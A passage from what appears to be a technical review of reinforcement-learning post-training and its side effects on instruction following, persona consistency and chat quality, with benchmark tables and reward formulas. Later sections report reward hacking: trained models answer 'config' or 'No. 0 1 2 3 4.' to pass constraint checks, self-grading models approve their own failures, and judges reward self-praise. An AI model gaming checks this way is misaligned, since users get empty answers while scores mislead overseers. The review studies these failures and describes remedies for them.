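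IFEval gives clearer evidence against the RL stage. Llama lost 15.2 points on it during RL, while gaining 24.2 on AlpacaEval. The loss doesn't depend on reasoning, since the Llama copy trained without it also fell, from 70.8 to 61.2. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether an answer obeys a rule such as "do not use commas". Longer answers may add to the problem, because they make a word limit or a ban on commas harder to obey. In a related pair of Llama models, RL lengthened the average answer by almost 170 words.

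A chat score therefore can't replace an instruction-following score. A user who needs a letter under 200 words might well prefer the original Llama, even though a developer who saw only the AlpacaEval column would think the model had improved at everything users ask for.

### An 8B model that outscores GPT-4o

The Llama model scores 58.7 on AlpacaEval, slightly higher than the 56.5 that Bhaskar and colleagues report for GPT-4o, a much larger model. That gap is small for a test with 805 instructions, so the two models are roughly level. The Llama model also leads on WildBench, by 50.4 to 46.2, but GPT-4o leads on Arena-Hard v2, by 32.1 to 22.9. GPT-4o was also the judge, so bias toward its own answers can't explain how well the Llama model did.

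The score shows that RL can make a small model's answers to mostly simple requests very appealing to a judge, but not that the model knows as much as GPT-4o or reasons as well. The small model also had an advantage, because it was trained to maximise a score for how much people would like an answer, and AlpacaEval estimates something very similar. If the reward model and the judge both give higher scores to answers with certain features, training can raise the benchmark score by adding those features.

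Results with a weaker reward model, ArmoRM, suggest that a model's AlpacaEval score can rise while its results on tests with more detailed criteria get worse. Training Llama-3.1-8B against ArmoRM raised its AlpacaEval score from 29.7 to 43.3, but lowered its WildBench score from −1.6 to −5.9 and its creative writing score from 75.1 to 63.3. With the usual reward model, all three scores rose.

Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for features that a judge might reward too generously. During RL, the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B added about three bullet points per answer. The share of answers that ended with an offer to continue the conversation rose by 23 percentage points, and the share containing self-praise, such as "Here is a comprehensive response", rose by 22. In a separate run, they added a reward bonus for using the word "absolutely". Within 70 steps the word appeared in 96% of the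 reasoning model's answers, compared with 19% for the model without reasoning, which caught up by step 100.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. An 8B model trained against one judge also scored above frontier models under another judge, without giving better answers.

Shared taste probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of preference training, though. Yin and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, regrade three of their models. The model trained on chat still beat the one trained on mathematics, but its lead on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13.

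### Keeping to a persona

Users and developers often assign a model a character, such as a patient teacher or a medieval knight, but a mathematics verifier gives no credit for staying in character. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026, *PerMix-RLVR*) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RL on GSM8K's school problems and tested it on PersonaGym, where judge models rate role-playing from 1 to 5. Their modified training method, also called PerMix-RLVR, puts a randomly chosen persona before each training problem but still rewards only the right answer.

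| Rating | Before | Ordinary RLVR | PerMix-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona consistency | 3.19 | 3.06 | 3.41 |
| Linguistic habits | 2.44 | 2.13 | 2.44 |
| Expected action | 2.69 | 2.84 | 2.97 |
| Action justification | 2.59 | 2.66 | 2.53 |
| Toxicity control | 2.91 | 3.25 | 3.03 |
| Mean | 2.76 | 2.79 | 2.87 |

Ordinary RLVR slightly lowered consistency, which Oh and colleagues treat as the main measure, but the mean rating didn't fall. The clearest loss was in linguistic habits, meaning how well the wording suits the character. All these figures rest on little data. With 16 personas and two judges, each rating is apparently an average of 32 scores, so the drop in consistency amounts to four points in total.

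Their explanation is that RLVR filters styles by how often they lead to right answers. Let $\mu(s,x)$ be the original model's chance of solving problem $x$ in style $s$, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the KL penalty. After training, the probability of each style is

$$\pi^*(s\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)\left[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s,x)\right]$$

Suppose a model is told to answer as a small child. It uses a childlike voice 80% of the time and a textbook voice otherwise, and it solves 20% of the problems it answers in the childlike voice and 80% of those it answers in the textbook voice. With $\beta=0.5$, training cuts the share of the childlike voice from 80% to 60%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the share falls to 50%, and the voice would disappear only if it never led to a right answer.

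This could explain a loss of character if the filter carries over from mathematics to role-play. It doesn't explain why PerMix-RLVR improved consistency, because the same formula favours the textbook voice even when the training prompts include personas. The KL penalty would then also limit changes on prompts with a persona, but this would only make the loss smaller, not produce a gain. PerMix-RLVR had a clearer benefit in mathematics. On MATH500, accuracy under the least helpful persona was 28.6% before training, 34.0% after ordinary RLVR and 41.0% after PerMix-RLVR.

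### Using feedback in a conversation

Most chat benchmarks score a single reply, but users often point out a mistake and ask for another attempt. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash further on mathematics alone, then tested it on visual puzzles, programming and linguistics problems while a teacher model commented on its attempts. Ordinary RL, with one attempt per problem, left the average score at 31.9%. RL on mathematics conversations that included the teacher's feedback raised it to 38.9%. Because the training subject was the same in both cases, the improvement in using feedback came from training with feedback.

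## Changes to training that limit the losses

Rewarding a model for matching a mathematics answer key gives it no credit for keeping to a word limit or writing a useful letter. Most remedies therefore reward other behavior as well. For example, training on unanswerable problems restored abstention, and a format reward helped one model on MathIF. Developers can also reorder the training stages or penalize drift from an earlier model. Each remedy has drawbacks, and constraint rewards in particular can teach a model to pass the checks without answering the request.

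### Adding constraints to the reward

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave RLVR its name and rewarded more than mathematics from the start. Their RL data combined school problems from GSM8K, harder problems from MATH, and prompts with IFEval's types of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues later took the 8B model from just before its RL stage and trained it on constraints alone, and then on constraints with a preference reward:

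| Training of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| SFT, DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| SFT, DPO, RL on mathematics and constraints (2024 release) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| SFT, DPO, RL on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| SFT, DPO, RL on constraints with a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | not reported |

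The mixed stage raised all four scores slightly. The table has no run on mathematics alone, so it doesn't show whether the constraints prevented a loss. RL on constraints alone raised IFEval by 11 points and IFBench by 19, but lowered AlpacaEval by 12.

For this training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new constraint types that appear in neither IFEval nor IFBench, and combined them with IFEval's own. IFBench scores rose from 7.0% to 48.1% for constraints on individual words, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% for counting constraints.

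Variety in the training data helped. Models trained on up to five or six constraints per prompt did better than those trained on up to three, although no IFEval prompt has more than three. Varying the numbers in the constraints also helped. A model trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits below 20 than a model trained on a wide range.

When RL and DPO were used to train on the same prompts, RL scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%. On IFBench, RL led by only 1.3 points, or about four test prompts. RL was therefore much better at teaching the constraints used in training, but there is only weak evidence that it generalised better.

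The preference reward in the last row was meant to stop the model from neglecting the request. An answer that earned anything from the verifier gained another point if a reward model rated it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. For a prompt with one constraint worth a point, an answer that complies earns 2 if it is rated above the threshold and 0.5 if it is not, while any answer that breaks the constraint earns 0.

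This change recovered most of the AlpacaEval loss, but the model kept less than half of the IFEval gain and about a quarter of the IFBench gain. That run lasted 1,100 steps, compared with 2,000 for a typical run in the paper, so some of the shortfall may come from shorter training.

### Checklists graded by a model

A program can't check whether a letter is polite or a summary covers the main points. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions and has a judge model answer them. In its simplest form, the reward is the share of questions answered yes.

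Suppose a prompt asks for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", and four attempts satisfy two, one, one and none of the three requirements. An all-or-nothing reward would give every attempt 0, so GRPO would learn nothing from them. The checklist rewards are 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, which give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. However, training now reinforces an answer that fails one requirement.

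A checklist can also reduce the judge's errors. If the judge's mistakes on $K$ questions are independent, the variance of their average is at most $1/(4K)$. In practice, the mistakes may not be independent, and averaging does not correct a judge that is consistently too lenient.

Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R7B on prompts with IFEval's constraint types. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists in advance. The RL data contained no mathematics, though the starting model had already undergone SFT on mathematics and code.

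| Reward | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| Checklist, 20B judge | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |
| Checklist, 120B judge | 85.0 | 90.2 | 40.0 |
| Rule-based verifier | 88.9 | 87.8 | 36.8 |

The gains on MATH500 are 2.0 and 2.6 points, or 10 and 13 problems. The typical error for a comparison of this size is about 1.5 points, so these gains are weak evidence that the checklist reward improves performance in mathematics. Learning to follow constraints doesn't seem to be the cause, because training with the rule-based verifier improved constraint-following more but raised MATH500 by only 0.2 points. The results are stronger evidence that training with the checklist reward did no serious harm to performance in mathematics. SFT on a stronger model's answers raised IFEval to 81.9 but lowered MATH500 to 83.6.

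With the weaker 20B judge, the checklist beat a single verdict on the whole answer by 3.4 points on IFEval, but with the 120B judge the single verdict was slightly ahead. Checklist quality also mattered: with the 20B judge, the result after 200 steps was 82.4 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists and 75.1 when the starting model wrote them.

Soft-SVeRL is a variant in which the model grades its own answers instead of using a separate judge. Without safeguards, the model learned to approve almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1. Dash and colleagues added labelled grading examples, recent answers from the model, and a penalty for approving failed answers, and the best version reached 77.0, far below the results with an outside judge. They didn't measure chat quality or grounding for any of these models.

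### Correctness first, preference second

Adding a preference score to a correctness reward can let a well-written wrong answer beat a clumsy right one. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, avoid this by ranking each group of answers by correctness and using the second score only to order answers that are equally correct. That score comes from a process reward model, which rates the steps of a solution. With $G$ answers, the answer ranked $\rho$ gets the advantage

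$$A=2-\frac{4(\rho-1)}{G-1}$$

Here is an invented group of five:

| Answer | Step score | GRPO, correctness only | Ranked by step score only | G3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, clear | 0.90 | +1.22 | +1 | +2 |
| Right, muddled | 0.40 | +1.22 | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong, polished | 0.95 | −0.82 | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong, plausible | 0.60 | −0.82 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, careless | 0.20 | −0.82 | −2 | −2 |

G3PO distinguishes a clear solution from a muddled one, which an answer key can't do. But its ranking has odd effects when most or all of the answers in a group are right or wrong. If all five answers are wrong, GRPO provides no training signal, but G3PO gives the highest-rated wrong answer an advantage of +2. If four are right, the lowest-rated correct answer gets an advantage of −1.

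On seven mathematics tests, a 7B Qwen model averaged 42.1% with G3PO and 37.4% with GRPO. With the best weighted sum of the two scores, it averaged 39.5%, so the ranking seems to help beyond the benefit of including the second score, although the mathematics results come from one run per method. On open-ended medical questions graded against written criteria, G3PO scored 48.1% and GRPO scored 45.4%.

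When Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long, the average answer grew from 395 to 740 tokens and the step score rose, but accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. With the two rewards simply added, length more than doubled and accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Longer answers would make word limits and full grounding harder to achieve. The method is a promising way to combine rewards, but the paper doesn't test instruction following, grounding or general chat, so it is not known whether the method would limit the losses on those tasks.

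### The order of the stages

Preference training can badly damage constraint following, as it did for the Llama model trained to reason before chatting. It therefore makes sense to put constraint training afterwards. *Nemotron-Cascade* gives scores for an 8B model that went through SFT and RLHF, followed by RL on constraints, mathematics, code and software engineering, in that order:

| Point in training | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
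|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 70.8 | 70.0 |
| After RLHF | 50.1 | 90.1 |
| End of training | 90.2 | 87.9 |

RLHF lowered the IFEval score by almost 21 points, or about 112 prompts. The later stages more than reversed this loss and lowered the Arena-Hard score by only 2.2 points. Since no score can exceed 100, the stages after constraint training can't have lowered the IFEval score by more than about 10 points, even though one of them was mathematics training. The final IFEval score is the better of the model's thinking and non-thinking results, so it may slightly overstate the model's performance.

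The largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, also kept its chat gains when RL was the last training stage. DPO raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 30.4 to 49.8 but lowered its MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9. RL then raised its MATH score to 67.3 and slightly improved its AlpacaEval and IFEval scores.

Wei and colleagues trained the same starting models on mathematics and constraints in both orders, and neither order worked well. When mathematics came first, constraint training sharply reduced the model's mathematical performance. When constraints came first, the model started to give answers immediately instead of working through the problem. After 20 steps of RL on mathematics, the model solved 47.7% of problems on every attempt and failed 50.8% on every attempt. Only 1.6% had mixed results, so GRPO had almost no training signal left.

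The constraint-trained models still had mathematical ability. When Wei and colleagues forced them to open with a step-by-step derivation, they solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts. The constraint reward probably favoured short openings because it gave no credit for the working. Fine-tuning on 50 worked solutions before constraint training delayed the shift to short openings, but by step 100 every answer to the AIME problems began with the result.

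*Nemotron-Cascade* also trained on constraints before mathematics, yet its model finished with 89.5% on AIME 2024. The model had already learned long reasoning through SFT, whereas Wei and colleagues started RL from models without that stage. This difference could explain why its reasoning survived, as it did in Dash and colleagues' experiments. A single RL stage that mixes both kinds of prompt might also help, because a model that answered immediately would lose reward on the mathematics problems. According to *Nemotron-Cascade*, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mix domains in this way, but Wei and colleagues didn't test it.

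*Nemotron-Cascade 2* adds on-policy distillation to repair losses between stages. The best intermediate copy of the model for each domain serves as a teacher. The current model writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. A copy saved when constraint following was at its best can restore that skill later. The model scored 83.1% on IFBench after its constraint stage and 82.9% at the end of training. There is no matching run without distillation, so distillation may not be the reason the score barely fell.

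The choice of teacher can greatly affect the results of distillation. When Wei and colleagues distilled a fully trained constraint model into a fresh copy of its starting model, the copy's average on 128 MATH-500 problems fell from 34.3% to 8.8%. Of four teachers saved earlier in training, at steps 20, 40, 60 and 80, the step-20 teacher preserved mathematics best and the step-40 teacher taught constraints best.

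### What a KL penalty can preserve

In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the same ratio of probabilities as in the reference model. This means the penalty can preserve habits that the reward doesn't measure, as long as they don't affect the chance of earning it.

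Suppose a model is asked, before training, to explain four musical terms under a difficult constraint. It writes full explanations 95% of the time, and a fifth of these comply, which is 19% of all answers. The other 5% of answers are bare lists of the terms, which always comply. Training with a very small $\beta$ leaves only compliant answers, so the share of bare lists rises from 5% to $5/24$, or 21%. A larger $\beta$ would keep more full explanations, but many would break the constraint.

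Two experiments found this kind of trade-off. Wei and colleagues tried penalties of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 while training a mathematics model to follow constraints. The largest penalty mostly preserved the model's mathematical ability but produced the smallest gains in instruction following. Weaker penalties only delayed the decline in mathematics.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on constraints and had a judge model rate its answers from 1 to 10:

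| Training | Constraints satisfied on IFBench | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| RL on constraints, $\beta=0.001$ | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| RL on constraints, $\beta=0.05$ | 23.0% | 3.98 |

The stronger penalty preserved answer quality but prevented almost all of the improvement. Even a strong penalty applies only to the training prompts, so it can't directly protect other tasks.

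### Full marks for almost nothing

The fall in answer quality under the weaker penalty came from answers that passed the checks but contained very little information. One IFBench task is to explain what a Python function does without repeating any word more than five times. Before constraint training, Qwen3-1.7B passed with a reasonable explanation. After training, it replied only "config", which passes because a one-word answer can't repeat a word.

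This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Pyatkin and colleagues saw signs of it in 2025, when a judge that ignored the constraints rated their model's answers from before RL higher than those from after.

Yoon and colleagues found similar answers from frontier models. When asked a question alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a good explanation, which three judges rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4." This answer got full credit on IFBench, but the judges rated it 2.00. Across the models tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers.

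Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since even a skilled writer would struggle to explain an idea under certain constraints. But the models with the highest constraint scores answered the plain requests well and lost the most quality when constraints were added. A model can therefore get a high IFBench score by meeting the constraints without answering the request well.

Released checkpoints of Olmo 3 follow the same pattern. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version after RL satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers than the DPO version it started from. Olmo 3's RL stage also rewarded other tasks, so these pairs can't show that the constraint reward was responsible.

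Their own training runs are better evidence, because the reward came only from satisfying constraints. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without thinking, and Tülu 3 8B. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. When an answer changed from failing the checks to passing them, its quality fell by about two points on average. Quality fell most on constraints about individual words, where constraint satisfaction also rose most.

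### A bonus for answers that fit the request

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the constraint reward leaves out. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and answer $y$,

$$p(y\mid x,c)\propto p(c\mid y,x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The first factor is whether the answer meets the constraints, which the verifier checks. The second is how likely the answer would be if the user had made the same request without constraints. "Config" is an unlikely reply to someone who wants a function explained, but the verifier's reward doesn't reflect that.

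Yoon and colleagues estimate the second factor with $\ell$, the average log probability per token that the model from before RL assigns to the answer, given only the request. This average is negative, and values closer to zero mean a more predictable answer.

Rewarding high values directly led Qwen3-1.7B to write long, repetitive answers, because repetition is easy to predict. The average answer length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell to 1.91, lower than with the constraint reward alone.

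Their solution, CALIF, rewards a range of values instead. Before RL, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The likelihoods of these two answers, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, set the lower and upper limits. If $v$ is the share of constraints an answer satisfies, its reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}v & \text{if }\ell<\ell_0\\ v+0.1 & \text{if }\ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1\text{ and }v>0\\ 0 & \text{if }\ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

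An answer that satisfies no constraints earns nothing. If $\ell_0$ happens to be above $\ell_1$, no answer gets the bonus.

Suppose the limits for one prompt are −1.8 and −1.1. These are the rewards for four possible answers:

| Answer | $\ell$ | Constraints met | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | −5.0 | all | 1 |
| Full explanation | −1.4 | all | 1.1 |
| Repeated phrases | −0.6 | all | 0 |
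| Full explanation | −1.3 | none | 0 |

A bonus of 0.1 has little effect in this group, where GRPO would give the one-word answer an advantage of +0.90 and the compliant explanation +1.09. The bonus matters much more once the model has learned to comply. If two answers in a group of four earn 1.1 and the other two earn 1, their advantages are +1 and −1 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so training then discourages the one-word answer.

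Across the five versions, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality about the same, at 4.59, but it improved constraint satisfaction less than half as much as the ordinary reward did. Tülu 3 8B trained with CALIF scored 29.8% on IFBench, close to the 30% that Pyatkin and colleagues got by adding a preference reward to the same starting model. CALIF needs no separate reward model or judge during training.

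Yoon and colleagues also tested the five versions on three benchmarks that grade answers against more varied criteria. Each version received nine scores. CALIF beat the starting model in 40 of the 45 comparisons, and the ordinary constraint reward did so in 14. Several scores come from the same answers, so the comparisons are not independent, and some differences are tiny. Still, such a consistent pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

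Three of the five comparisons that CALIF lost were on the same score, which measures how useful and factually correct the answers are. The average for that score was 57.7 before RL, 57.6 with CALIF and 51.4 with the ordinary reward. CALIF avoided the large drop but didn't make the answers more useful. Its bonus also doesn't check facts, because a false statement can be as predictable as a true one.
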